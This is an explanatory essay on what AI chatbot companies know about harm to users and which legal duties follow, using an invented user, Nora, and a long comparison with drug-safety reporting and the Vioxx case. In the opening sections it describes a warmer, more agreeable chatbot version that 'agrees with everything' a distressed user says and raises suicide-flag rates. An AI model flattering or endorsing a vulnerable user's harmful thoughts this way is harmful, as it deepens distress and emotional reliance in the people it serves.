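# What AI companies know about harm to their users, and when they must act on it

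## What counts as knowing about harm, and which duties can follow

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, have a lot of information about their users. They collect telemetry, which is data recorded automatically about how a product is used. They run classifiers, programs that label a message, a conversation or a user, for example as showing signs of suicidal intent. They also test their products, answer complaints and do research. They can learn from these sources that some users are in distress, or that some have grown attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance. Private plaintiffs and state governments have sued over harms of this kind, and much in these cases depends on what the company knew. In law, a company's knowledge includes more than what someone was actually aware of.

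Nora, an invented user, is 31 and has moved to a city where she knows nobody. In March she asks a chatbot about recipes and a difficult manager. In April she writes to it most evenings about being lonely. By the end of May she is telling it, at three in the morning, that her family would be better off without her.

The company's classifier has put 41 labels, called flags, on Nora's messages, most of them in May. No employee reads them. The analytics team has her session lengths, which have gone from twelve minutes a day to almost three hours, but it looks at averages over millions of accounts. The growth team has randomly assigned her to one half of an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. Her half gets a warmer, more agreeable chatbot. That version raises daily use by 4 per cent. It also raises the share of users with a suicide flag from 0.10 to 0.13 per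 cent, a result that appears on the last slide of a presentation about retention. Then Nora's sister writes to customer support that Nora talks to the thing all night and it agrees with everything she says. A support worker replies with a list of helplines and closes the ticket. A researcher circulates a report that the heaviest users show the most emotional reliance. The researcher cannot tell whether the chatbot causes it or whether lonely people use chatbots more.

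### The population, the product and the person

The researcher knows about the whole population of users, usually through prevalence, the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period. A prevalence figure shows how many people are exposed if the product responds badly. It can't establish alone that the product hurt anyone, because among millions of people some will be suicidal whatever a chatbot company does.

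The growth team knows something about the product. Suppose each half of the test had 500,000 users. Then 500 users of the old version and 650 users of the warmer version got a suicide flag, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. Because the company assigned users at random, it can conclude that the new version caused the extra flags. It is less certain that the new version caused extra distress, since people may tell a warm chatbot things they would have kept from a cool one. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the conversations or survey the users.

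Knowledge about one person is a different kind of knowledge, and only the support worker has it. The sister's email identifies Nora by name and describes her getting worse. The test result gives only the chance that Nora's flag is one of the extra ones. About 500 of the 650 flagged users in her half would have been flagged under the old version too, so on these figures alone that chance is 150 in 650, or 23 per cent. A company can therefore have good evidence that a version does harm without knowing which users it has harmed. Staff can also know that one user is in danger and have no reason to blame the product.

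### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what people in the company knew. Courts can read this narrowly. For example, the Colorado Court of Appeals (2014) quoted an earlier ruling that required a landowner to have "an active awareness of the dangerous condition". Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it.

The line between them is blurred, as an example in DeMott's *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (2003) shows. An estate agent notices small piles of sawdust around the foundations of a house. She knows that sawdust suggests termites, but she doesn't check further because she does not want to delay the sale. She has "reason to know" about the termites, and English judges speak of "blind-eye knowledge" in such cases. If she had never visited the house, she would have had no reason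 to know. The "should know" standard might still apply to her, but only if she had a duty to someone to inspect it.

The last slide in the growth team's presentation is a warning sign of possible harm. A company that never compared flags between the two versions would not have seen that sign, so its responsibility depends on whether it had a duty to look.

American regulations on ordinary consumer goods require firms to study customer complaints, injury claims and test data. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019), the Commission treats a firm as knowing "what it would have known if it had exercised due care" to check complaints. The Commission's section on *Imputed knowledge* had the same wording in February 2026. Firms may not wait until they are certain before they report, but they can report without admitting that the product is dangerous. A "knowing"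 violation includes presumed knowledge, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026), and civil penalties run to $120,000 per violation, up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations. The Commission wrote these rules for the products it regulates and limits its account of "defect" to them, so the rules can serve only as a model for chatbots.

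### Knowledge scattered among employees

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it what its people know, under a basic rule called imputation. Loewenstein (2013) states in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* that what an agent learns in the course of working for a principal counts as the principal's knowledge, unless the agent was acting entirely against the principal. This holds even if the agent told no one. DeMott defends this on the basis of incentives, because employees often sense that their superiors would rather not hear bad news, and an outsider could seldom prove such an understanding.

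Under that rule, the company probably counts as knowing what the sister's email said, provided that such complaints matter to a support worker's job. A golf-car case is similar. In 2003 a lawyer wrote to the manufacturer, Textron, for the family of someone who had died after falling off the back of one of its cars, and asked for a warning there. Textron's assistant general counsel requested details and apparently passed nothing on. Another man fell in 2006 and was seriously injured. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire listed the letter among the evidence of what Textron knew, and let the plaintiffs argue at trial that the company should have warned people after the sale.

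Deciding what a company knows is harder when no single employee knows enough. Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, imagines a bank where one teller knows of a $5,500 withdrawal and a teller at another branch knows of a second by the same customer. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling over $10,000. Nobody knows that this customer's withdrawals need reporting. A court that merely adds up what the three employees know would credit the bank with three facts, but not with the conclusion that it must report the withdrawals. Crediting the bank with everything that follows from those facts would make it logically omniscient. Courts have used "collective knowledge" for both ideas, often without noticing the difference.

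Sources disagree about how widely courts accept the doctrine. Diamantis says few have adopted it, while *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law-review piece on corporate crime, says most federal appeals circuits have. In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) suggest that judges endorse the doctrine in general terms but become sceptical when it would decide whether a company is liable, which would explain the disagreement. In the founding case, against the Bank of New England in 1987, the appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. But on intent, the court relied on a single head teller who knew the rule and broke it. All three writers work for a firm that defends companies, and they welcome a narrow doctrine. Even so, they warn that judges dislike companies that keep their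 departments apart on purpose, and that prosecutors may treat "siloing" as deliberate.

This dispute matters for fraud, crimes and punitive damages. It matters less in an ordinary negligence suit, where "should have known" is enough. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) proposes that courts ask how peer companies would have handled the same information. His other essay would have courts also consider the cost of a system that would have connected the pieces. This proposal is not the law, but Nora's company would do badly under it if, as seems likely, its flags, test groups and support tickets all carry the same account number.

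### The flag that nobody read

Nora's 41 flags fit none of this well. Imputation attributes people's knowledge to a company, and a classifier is not a person. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on corporate knowledge and AI, points out that existing doctrines assume a firm knows no more than its people do.

Some of the closest rulings come from the law of police searches. Google's software compares the hash value of users' files, a kind of digital fingerprint, with those of known images of child sexual abuse, and the company reports the matches. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a government agent went beyond Google's own search and violated the defendant's rights by opening files Google had reported. The "critical fact" was that no Google employee had looked at them, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private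 Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment*, which also describes growing disagreement among the appeals courts. *United States v. Maher* likewise involved a file that Google reported based only on a match. The judges in these cases were deciding what the police may do, not what a company knows, but they took seriously the difference between a file that software has matched and one that a person has viewed.

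A hash match is also far better evidence than a suicide flag, because a person has already examined the matching image, while the flag is only a classifier's estimate. Suppose that one in a thousand of a service's ten million users is in real danger in a given week, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It will flag 9,000 people who are in danger and 99,900 who are not, so about one flagged user in twelve is at risk. Forty-one flags on one account are stronger evidence than one flag, though a novelist writing about a suicide could trigger as many.

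So it is hard to argue that the company actually knew about Nora. The stronger case against it is that its managers know the classifier produces thousands of flags, that a fair number are right, and that nobody reads them. That is actual knowledge, and it looks much like the sawdust example. Copyright law already has a similar category. The Eleventh Circuit has explained that an online service can lose its legal protection if it leaves up infringing material of which it has "actual or red flag knowledge".

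Constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known, gives companies less reason to avoid looking for harm. A company that declines to look can still be held liable, and one that looks and acts sensibly on imperfect data has a defence. Companies would be safest reading nothing if only human reading counted as knowledge, and safest building no classifier if every flag counted as full knowledge of that user's condition.

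### What a company might have to do

Knowledge matters because of the duties it can bring with it. Five come up repeatedly in disputes about chatbots.

| Duty | What it could mean for Nora's company | Knowledge that bears on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Read a sample of conversations behind the extra flags | Any kind, even if weak |
| Disclose to regulators or the public | Report the test result; publish prevalence figures | Population and product |
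| Warn users | Tell users of the warmer version about the risk | Product |
| Change or withdraw the product | Put everyone back on the old version | Product |
| Intervene for one person | Have a trained employee read Nora's conversations and offer help | The person |

The order of the table makes some ethical sense. Reading a sample of conversations costs little and commits the company to nothing, so a faint signal is reason enough to do it. Calling the police to someone's home can do harm, and if only one alarm in twelve is true, most of the calls would be about people who were in no danger. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may act too early on poor data or too late on good data. A chatbot company has less excuse for either mistake, since it can run the test that settles the matter.

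American law does not follow this order. Courts usually impose a duty to investigate indirectly, by holding companies responsible for what they "should have known". A duty to report to a regulator normally requires a statute, like the one that makes drug companies report harms. *Information About Data*, a law article on how companies handle data, argues for rules that specify what firms must disclose and who must sign the disclosures, since such rules would force firms to find things out. American courts generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger or to control what one person does to another, except within special relationships such as that of therapist and patient. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a Florida case over a university shooting in which, the plaintiff alleges, ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according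 to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The main claims in American law

A plaintiff in **negligence** must show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care, that it fell short, and that this caused an injury. The company's knowledge matters to whether the harm was foreseeable. The more it knew or should have known about a danger, the more care a reasonable company would have taken. Causation is the hard part because many factors influence a suicide, as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* stresses. Civil courts ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. The 23 per cent from the A/B test is well below that standard, so Nora's lawyers would need the conversations themselves.

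The test would help them more with a **design defect** claim. The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that are not binding until a court adopts them. Under section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Finding an alternative usually requires expensive experts, but here the company was already running one in the other half of the test. Some states do not require proof of an alternative. According to *Jenks*, New Hampshire's highest court rejected section 2(b) as an undue burden on injured people.

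**Failure to warn** requires, in LawShelf's summary, that the manufacturer knew or should have known of a substantial risk, that users would not find it obvious, and that the risk justified the cost of a warning. That concerns what the company knew when it supplied the product. If it learns of the danger later, section 10 of the same Restatement applies, the **post-sale duty to warn**. A seller is liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have done so, which means that all four of these conditions hold:

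1. The seller knows, or ought reasonably to know, of a substantial risk that the product will hurt people or damage property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Manufacturers have long feared a duty to warn customers about defects discovered after a sale. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes two product liability scholars, Henderson and Twerski, who called it "timeless" and a "monster duty". Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) describes opponents who point to the difficulty of tracing customers when a product changes hands, and supporters who reply that the manufacturer is the one who hears about defects discovered later. Many courts have adopted some version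 of the duty. In New Jersey, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, it can arise from what a manufacturer should have known (constructive knowledge) as well as from what it actually knew. Other courts have been more reluctant. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), Minnesota's highest court found that the maker of a ventilator's motor had no duty to warn its users of a potential fire hazard.

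The old objection about tracing customers hardly applies to a chatbot with user accounts, because the company knows who is using the warmer version and can message them immediately. The third condition is more doubtful, since a person in Nora's state may be unable to act on a warning, and a notice doesn't protect users who dismiss it. "After sale" is also an odd description of a service that the company supplies afresh every day. A court might treat each new version as a new distribution and apply the ordinary duty to warn instead.

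Section 10 covers only warnings. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive required the recall or the seller began one and carried it out carelessly.

The law of **deceptive practices** compares what a company told consumers with the facts. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Commission need not prove an intent to deceive. A company's internal data can be evidence that its claims are misleading, as the growth team's last slide could be if the company said the chatbot was safe for lonely people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, chiefly for making unfounded claims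 of safety. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

Actual knowledge matters most for **punitive damages**, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard of others' safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved, for instance by knowingly disregarding the danger or approving what was done, so a support worker's knowledge is not enough. Plaintiffs therefore need to learn which executives saw the slide, but Cen (2026) describes how barriers to evidence in AI cases can be insurmountable in practice for people without the access, expertise or money.

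### Whether these rules reach chatbots at all

Design defect and the Restatement's duties to warn apply to products, and companies argue that a chatbot is a service that delivers words. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbots of Character.AI, made that argument in *Garcia*, a Florida suit over a minor's conversations. In a motion quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company said product liability does not cover "intangible content and ideas". The judge let the claims proceed in 2025, but lawyers still disagree about what she decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says she rejected the argument that software is categorically not a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Negligence does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

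Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. A chatbot's text comes from the company's own system, and Fortune (2025) quotes the opinion that the protection "almost certainly" does not cover it. No court has settled the question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* finds that nobody has materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text, and suggests this is because a company that did so might get a ruling that its chatbot's output is not speech. Courts have handled the early chatbot cases under ordinary tort principles, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

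The remaining obstacle, the First Amendment, is probably the larger one. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) begins with two foragers who trusted a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. If a chatbot's answers have the same protection as that book, most tort claims about their content will fail too, as AEI argues they should. Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over conduct and design. A court in the social-media litigation accepted a similar distinction, between harm from content and harm from a platform's design features. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* discusses the ruling, which Meta says it will appeal. The distinction is harder to maintain for a chatbot, since the warmth of Nora's version is a design choice that exists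 only in the words it produces. A deceptive-practice claim avoids most of this problem because it concerns what the company itself told the public, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

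## Drug safety: reporting rules and the Vioxx case

When Nora's sister wrote to customer support, the chatbot company was free to send back a list of helplines and close the ticket, whereas a drug company that receives a letter like hers has a deadline for reporting it. Medicines regulators have worked for decades on a problem that chatbot companies now face: how to handle scattered reports of harm when nobody can say whether the product caused it. They call this work pharmacovigilance, which means collecting and assessing evidence of a medicine's harms after it goes on sale, and acting on that evidence.

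### One letter and its deadline

Suppose a woman in Ohio writes to the maker of a new arthritis pill. Her brother, who is 58, had a heart attack three weeks after he started taking it and spent five days in hospital. She adds that he smokes, and that their father had a heart attack at about the same age.

The company has good reason to doubt that its pill caused the harm, but its doubts don't affect whether it must report the event. The federal rule, 21 CFR 314.80 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*), covers any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdoses and cases where the drug fails to work.

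How fast the company must report an event depends on whether it is serious and whether it is unexpected. An event is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other medical events can count as serious if a doctor judges that the patient may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The rule gives the development of drug dependency as an example. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, even if the company's scientists could have predicted it from the drug's chemistry. An event is also unexpected if it is more severe than the label describes, such as the death of liver tissue when the label mentions only raised liver enzymes.

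The brother's heart attack is serious because it put him in hospital. If the label doesn't mention heart attacks, it is also unexpected, and the company must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after receiving the letter. This deadline applies even if the company has no medical opinion on the cause. The company must then investigate promptly and send whatever it learns within another 15 days. If the sister and the hospital don't answer, it must keep a record of having tried. The report identifies the brother by a code instead of his name. It has fields for the dose, the dates of treatment, the lot number and his other medicines, and for whether the event eased when he stopped the drug and whether it came back when he started again. The last two are often the best clues to the cause.

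The company describes events that are not both serious and unexpected in periodic reports, which it files every quarter for three years after approval and yearly after that. Each report contains the company's analysis and the actions it took in response, such as changing the label or starting a study. Under the same rule, the company must review safety information from any source, foreign or domestic, including unpublished scientific papers, and must keep its records, including raw data, for ten years.

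A drug company admits nothing by filing a report, as is also true for makers of ordinary consumer goods. Lawyers therefore have one less reason to advise silence, although the report still establishes that the company knew of the possible harm by a certain date.

Studies are an important exception. If the heart attack happens to someone in a study of a drug already on sale, the company must file a 15-day report only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. This makes some sense, because a study with a comparison group is better evidence of whether the drug causes heart attacks than anyone's opinion of a single case. But it leaves the judgement about causation to the company, and people fought over that judgement in the Vioxx case.

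The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug if the company fails to keep records or submit reports. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer advocacy newsletter, urges the agency to start using that power, citing a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* as evidence that illegal reporting delays are widespread.

### Thirty reports where two would be normal

On its own, the letter is almost worthless as evidence, because some 58-year-old men who smoke will have heart attacks whatever pills they take. It becomes useful when someone compares it with other reports in regulators' large databases to look for safety signals. A safety signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to need checking.

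A common way to screen a database is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a given event with the share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Suppose the database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern the arthritis pill.

| | Reports of heart attack | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The arthritis pill | a = 30 | b = 970 |
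| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 |

Heart attacks make up 30 of the pill's 1,000 reports, or 3 per cent. For all other drugs, they make up 200 of 99,000, or about 0.2 per cent. The ratio of the two shares is about 14.9 (0.03 divided by 0.00202). If heart attacks were reported at the same rate for the pill as for other drugs, they would make up about two of its 1,000 reports.

Under the usual rule of thumb, a pairing of drug and event is worth investigating if there are at least three reports, the ratio is 2 or more, and a chi-squared statistic is 4 or more. The chi-squared condition means, roughly, that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. Some organisations instead require the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval to be above 1. The pill easily meets either standard, with a chi-squared statistic over 300 and an interval that starts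 at about 10.

The ratio of 15 doesn't mean that the pill makes a heart attack 15 times as likely, because the four numbers count reports, and nobody knows how many patients took the drugs. Thirty reports might come from 20,000 users or from five million. People with arthritis are older than people who take acne treatments or contraceptives, so heart attacks will make up a larger share of their reports whatever drug they take. Publicity also distorts the ratio. If a newspaper story about nausea prompted 2,000 extra reports of nausea from people taking the pill, the ratio for heart attacks would fall to about 5, even though the patients' risk of a heart attack hadn't changed.

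A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), the main European guidance, advises companies and regulators to use judgement, because some pairings of drug and illness with high ratios need no further work and some with unremarkable ratios do. Reviewers then consider whether the timing fits, whether higher doses bring more cases, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether the illness has another likely cause. They also look at how many people took the drug and how common the illness is anyway. They call the signal validated if the evidence justifies further analysis, but they may still refute it after a full assessment.

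Companies in the European Union must look for such patterns as well as pass on individual reports. Under the same guidance, they should continuously monitor the safety of their medicines. Once a company establishes that it has an "emerging safety issue", such as an unexpectedly high rate of deaths in a study, it has three working days to tell the authorities. Since August 2025, every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area has also had to monitor EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. This duty previously covered only a pilot list of substances. The same reform abolished the separate form that companies used to notify validated signals, according to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025). Companies now handle most signals through their own procedures, their periodic reports and applications to change the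 product information.

American companies must also review what they receive, but the 15-day deadline applies to individual cases. The EU has deadlines for individual cases too, but it also has a three-day deadline for reporting a conclusion about a pattern. Such a conclusion is closer to the kind of knowledge Nora's company had in its A/B test.

PRAC, a European committee on medicine safety, can then take up the signal. According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the committee may decide that routine monitoring is enough, request more data, or recommend a safety study. It can also recommend a change to the product information or a letter to doctors, or have national authorities or the European Commission start a formal review of the drug. Companies usually get two months to supply data, and the committee then takes 60 days to assess them, so the process can take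 four months even when everyone takes the signal seriously.

### Who has to change the label

In the United States the company has to act first. The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in April 2000 with a migraine, and a physician assistant injected Wyeth's nausea drug, Phenergan, straight into a vein. Some of the drug entered an artery. Gangrene set in, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. The label warned about gangrene from injection into an artery, but did not specifically warn that injecting the drug straight into a vein was much riskier than using a drip. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million.

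Wyeth argued that a state jury could not require a different label from the one the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the manufacturer bears responsibility for its label "at all times". FDA rules let a company add or strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for approval of the change, without waiting for a decision. The company must have newly acquired information, which can be a new analysis of old data. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and Wyeth learned of the first in 1967. The Court reasoned that as more occurred, Wyeth could have analysed the reports and strengthened the warning. That comes close to constructive knowledge, since the Court considered what the company would have learned from reports it already had.

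Under the regulations, a company must revise a drug's label once there is "reasonable evidence of an association of a serious hazard with a drug", even if there is no proof that the drug causes the hazard. A company can escape liability if it has clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the warning. Wyeth had no such evidence, though the three dissenting justices read the agency's correspondence differently and suggested that the clinician was to blame for the injury.

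In 2007, after Levine's injury, Congress gave the FDA power to require a new label based on safety information that emerged after a drug's approval. Before then, including when Vioxx was on sale, the FDA could ask and negotiate, but it could not order a company to revise a label. The 2007 law also confirmed that companies remain responsible for updating their labels, and it left out a Senate proposal that would have required the FDA to approve every change in advance.

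### Investors and statistical significance

A company may also have to tell investors about reports of harm that are too few to prove its product was the cause. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned Zicam, a cold remedy. Some patients had lost their sense of smell after using it. Zicam products brought in about 70 per cent of Matrixx's revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement in 10b-5 Action*.

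Investors alleged that Matrixx knew of these reports while it predicted that revenue would rise by 50 and then 80 per cent. It also publicly dismissed the link and called the safety of the key ingredient, zinc gluconate, well established. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2011), the complaint alleged that the company had evidence of a biological link and had done no studies to disprove it. In February 2004 the share price fell from $13.05 to $9.94 in one day.

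Matrixx replied that the number of reports was not statistically significant. It argued that if companies had to disclose every report, they would flood the market with unreliable information, and investors could no longer pick out what mattered. National Law Review describes this as Matrixx's central argument, and the worry is reasonable.

The Court unanimously rejected statistical significance as the test. Doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so a reasonable investor might too. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, whether the reports matter to investors depends on their source, content and context. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality* stresses that companies still don't have to disclose adverse event reports in every case. The justices assumed that the allegations were true and let the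 suit go ahead, without finding that Matrixx had deceived anyone.

The Court was right about the statistics. Suppose a drug triples the risk of some injury from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and a company tests it on 8,000 people, half of them taking a placebo. On average, it would see 0.4 cases in the placebo group and 1.2 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A company that waited for statistical significance would wait a very long time, and the evidence would come from injuries to its customers. Matrixx got into trouble because of its own reassurances, much as a company does in a claim for deceptive practices.

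### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Merck designed the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) to be easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen. Those drugs block both COX-2, an enzyme that drives inflammation, and COX-1, an enzyme that protects the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump together. Vioxx blocked only COX-2. The potential benefit was large, since one estimate linked the older drugs to 16,500 deaths a year in the United States from stomach and gut complications.

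Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, which enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. Half took 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and half took a standard dose of naproxen. The median patient stayed in the trial for nine months. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000.

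Patients taking rofecoxib had fewer stomach problems than those taking naproxen, as Merck had hoped. They had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for the naproxen group. (A hundred patient-years could be 100 people for one year or 50 people for two.) But 0.4 per cent of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group.

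Either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, or both. Merck favoured the naproxen explanation. The paper used rofecoxib as the baseline and gave naproxen a relative risk of 0.2, which presented the difference as a reduction with naproxen rather than an increase with rofecoxib. Merck's explanation was plausible, because naproxen stops platelets from clumping, much as aspirin does, and the researchers had allowed before the trial for the possibility that it would lower the rate of clots. It was also plausible that rofecoxib was causing heart attacks, because COX-2 inhibitors reduce prostacyclin, which helps to prevent clots, while leaving platelets free to form them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right.

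The published percentages came from 17 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen. If the naproxen explanation was right and rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about three quarters of heart attacks. In most large trials, aspirin prevents between a fifth and a third. But with so few heart attacks the estimate was very uncertain, and the data were compatible with naproxen preventing as few as 28 per cent, so an effect the size of aspirin's was just possible.

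### The three missing heart attacks

There were in fact 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. Five years after publication, the journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that three of these were missing from the data they had received. They had learned of the three cases in 2001, when the FDA published updated figures, but had assumed that these came too late for the authors to include. Then lawyers suing Merck used a subpoena to obtain an internal memo dated 5 July 2000, four and a half months before publication. It showed that at least two of the authors knew about the three cases at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions. The editors also found from a computer disk that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted in May 2000. Curfman told reporters that a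 Merck editor had deleted the data, according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*.

Merck answered that the three heart attacks happened after the cut-off date it had set in advance for the analysis, and that they did not materially change the paper's conclusions. According to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*, Merck also said that it had disclosed the heart attacks to the FDA in 2000, that they came up at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, and that it had mentioned them in many press releases.

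Fixing a cut-off in advance is good practice because it stops researchers from choosing the date that makes their product look best, but they can still add a sentence about later events. Based on the editors' figures, each group had about 383 patient-years of exposure after the cut-off, and in that time there were three heart attacks with rofecoxib and none with naproxen.

The three cases affected some conclusions more than others. The relative risk with rofecoxib rose from 4.25 to 5.00, which seems minor. But the smallest protective effect of naproxen consistent with the data rose from 28 to 40 per cent. An effect like aspirin's had been just inside the margin of error and was now just outside it, so Merck's explanation had become harder to believe as a full account.

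The paper also reported that the difference in heart attacks was not significant among patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin. All three missing cases belonged to this group. Including them changed the count from 9 heart attacks against 4 to 12 against 4, and the confidence interval for the relative risk from 0.63–10.02 to 0.91–12.78. Strictly speaking, Merck had a point, because the difference was still not significant. But the editors called the contrast between the two kinds of patient misleading. They had the better argument, because a threefold difference that narrowly misses significance is poor grounds for telling doctors that the problem is confined to people with existing heart disease.

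The regulator had the full numbers well before the journal's readers did. A company's duty to inform a regulator is separate from its duty to inform the people who prescribe or use its product, and it can meet one while falling short on the other.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The answer on naproxen came from APPROVe, a trial Merck began in 2000 to test its hope that rofecoxib would prevent bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported on 2,586 patients who took either 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day or a placebo. Independent committees checked every suspected clot without knowing which patients were taking the drug.

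Forty-six patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had confirmed clots. Adjusted for time in the trial, the risk was nearly twice as high on rofecoxib.

| Trial and outcome | Rofecoxib | Comparison group | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, heart attacks as published | 17 | 4 (naproxen) | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
| VIGOR, with the three omitted cases | 20 | 4 (naproxen) | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
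| APPROVe, all confirmed clots | 46 | 26 (placebo) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

A placebo does not prevent heart attacks, so the naproxen explanation could not account for the increased risk in APPROVe. It may still have partly explained the VIGOR result. The increase in risk was smaller in APPROVe than in VIGOR, as would be expected if naproxen gave some protection, but APPROVe also used a lower dose and enrolled different patients. Ten people died in each APPROVe group.

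In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months and diverged only afterwards. This finding mattered in court because it suggested that people who had taken the drug briefly had no claim. In 2006 the researchers corrected a statistical error and withdrew their statement that the rates diverged only after 18 months.

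The trial ended on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of its safety board and steering committee. Merck took Vioxx off the market the same day. Thousands of former users sued. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, and in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims, without admitting fault.

Reports from doctors and patients would probably never have settled whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. In the APPROVe trial, the heart attack rate was about 3 per 1,000 patients a year on placebo and 7 on Vioxx. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug could expect one heart attack about every three years instead of every seven, and would have no reason to suspect the drug. Reporting systems are good at finding injuries that are rare without the drug, such as gangrene after an injection. When a drug makes a common illness somewhat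 more common, detecting the increase usually takes a randomised trial.

### When Merck had to act

There is no single date, because it takes less evidence to justify an investigation than a warning, and less to justify a warning than a withdrawal.

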